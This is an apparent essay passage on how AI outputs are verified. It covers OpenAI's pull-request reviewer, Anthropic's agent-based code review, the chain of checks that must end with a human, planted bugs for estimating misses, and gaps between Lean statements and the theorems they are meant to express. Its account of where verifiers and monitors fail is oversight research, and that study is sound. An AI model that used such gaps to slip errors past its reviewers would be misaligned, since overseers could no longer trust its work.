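Developers already rely on AI checkers for code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reviewer that OpenAI trained to comment on pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. In October 2025, the reviewer handled more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company. Unlike CriticGPT, it can read the rest of the program and run code.

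They trained it to avoid false alarms even at the cost of missing some bugs, because people stop using a noisy tool. A comment is worth making if

P(right) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(wrong) × cost of a false alarm

is positive. Suppose a bug would cost an hour later, a comment takes 5 minutes to check, and a false alarm costs another 10. The comment is then worth making if it has more than a 21% chance of being right. A correct comment about a trivial matter that saves 4 minutes isn't worth making at all. But if the bug would cost ten hours, even a 3% chance is enough. For rare, disastrous faults, the same formula therefore favours a reviewer that raises many false alarms, and someone has to read them all.

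Programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the comments. This suggests that many comments were useful, but programmers may also change code that was fine, and the figure doesn't measure missed bugs. On pull requests written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, 46% of comments led to a change, compared with 53% on human ones. Trębacz and colleagues think this suggests that the reviewer is similarly effective on both. But the agent and the reviewer are the same underlying model, and these figures don't count bugs that it overlooks in both roles.

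Anthropic has gone further in replacing human reading. According to *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026), Claude writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Several agents search each pull request for bugs, and verifiers vote on every reported bug before a person sees it. A classifier then decides whether zero, one or two people must approve the change.

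Between June and September 2026, the number of merged changes more than doubled, while the share the team had to undo fell by over 40%. If the number had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would have undone 20% more changes in total. These figures reflect automatic tests and gradual releases as well, so they don't isolate the effect of the AI reviewers. The process also relies on undoing mistakes quickly, which is much harder when people have already acted on a flawed argument.

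Checking itself takes time and effort. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that the team's post also describes a change that went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight, and a reviewer that spent most of its effort on code that predated the change.

### Who checks the verifier

The main objection to this use of verifiers is that they may inherit errors from their training labels. Human labels are likely to pass on human blind spots. Using a model's labels instead avoids the human graders' mistakes but may pass on the model's, so somebody has to check that model. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a theoretical paper on supervising AI output, argues that handing over verification starts a chain of checks that has to end with a human reviewer. It adds that people are especially likely to miss rare errors, so the remaining errors may become harder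 to catch as AI improves.

A common argument for trained verifiers is that they make the human reviewer's job easier, because confirming a reported bug is easier than finding one. Saunders and colleagues call this a key assumption of their approach. If it holds, a verifier can also help people find errors that its labels miss. Huang and colleagues found such errors when they examined 50 cases in which strong models had rejected proofs that human graders had passed. They agreed with the models in 27. Planting bugs also helps, because the person who plants a bug knows the correct label even if no reviewer would have found it.

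The evidence supports the reply well for faults that a person can test separately, such as a wrong calculation, a claim with a counterexample or the path that slips past the "/safedir" check. The evidence is weaker for unjustified leaps, the flaw that strong models most often missed in the proofs Kong and colleagues collected. If a verifier reports that a step needs more justification, only someone who knows the field can tell whether the proof has a gap or leaves out something routine. A non-expert would have struggled to dismiss the overly strict objections GPT-5.5-xhigh made to valid proofs.

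Breaking a report into smaller questions might help, but *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that while this makes each check easier, it also creates new sources of error.

The reply also applies only to faults that the verifier reports. When it reports none, the person has to trust its track record. Developers can estimate how often it misses faults by planting some in sound work, but McAleese and colleagues warn that planted bugs differ considerably from the ones models make naturally. The estimate would be least reliable for solvers stronger than any the developers have studied.

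### What a formal check leaves for people to read

A proof in Lean avoids this problem because the computer checks every step. If Lean accepts the proof, the whole derivation is correct, regardless of its length or who wrote it, as long as Lean itself works properly (its core had a bug in 2026). But the check covers only the statement as written in Lean, which may not match what its author intended.

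Kevin Buzzard's Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. A natural way to write this in Lean uses the natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. The statement is then false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, but would reject any proof of it. Accidentally making a statement too easy would be more dangerous, because it can then have a valid proof.

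In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI, fewer than half of them with Lean code. Buzzard reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. The paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, comes with Lean code whose main result is one of the paper's corollaries. A reader who knew only that the paper's code passed could easily believe that Lean had confirmed the conjecture.

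Reading the statement can be a lot of work. The company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The file with the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-written code, but a person only has to read the 5,600 or so lines (about 2%) that contain the definitions that determine what the theorem means. Even so, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the list. He considers the existence of the proof the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

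The same division of labour can extend beyond mathematics. Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov (2026), in *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers*, have a language model propose the starting assumptions of a scientific argument, a person review them, and Lean check everything built on them. They think the effort of re-checking results is now the bottleneck in research with AI. Under their scheme, people still have to decide whether an experimental result is sound and whether an assumption applies to the case at hand.

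Verifiers that work in ordinary language are still useful for checking arguments that nobody has formalised, including most of OpenAI's 722 papers, and the assumptions behind a formal proof. Lean can also supply some of the labels that experts can't, as it did for *LeanPRM*, although a failed attempt to formalise a proof doesn't show that the proof is wrong.

A verifier could also compare a formal statement with the theorem it is meant to express. A mismatch can be easy to confirm. Someone who would not have noticed the problem with the Lean statement of Fermat's Last Theorem can check it by setting a, b and c to zero. A report that the two match is much harder to check. For a theorem with 5,600 lines of definitions, someone still has to read them or trust the verifier.
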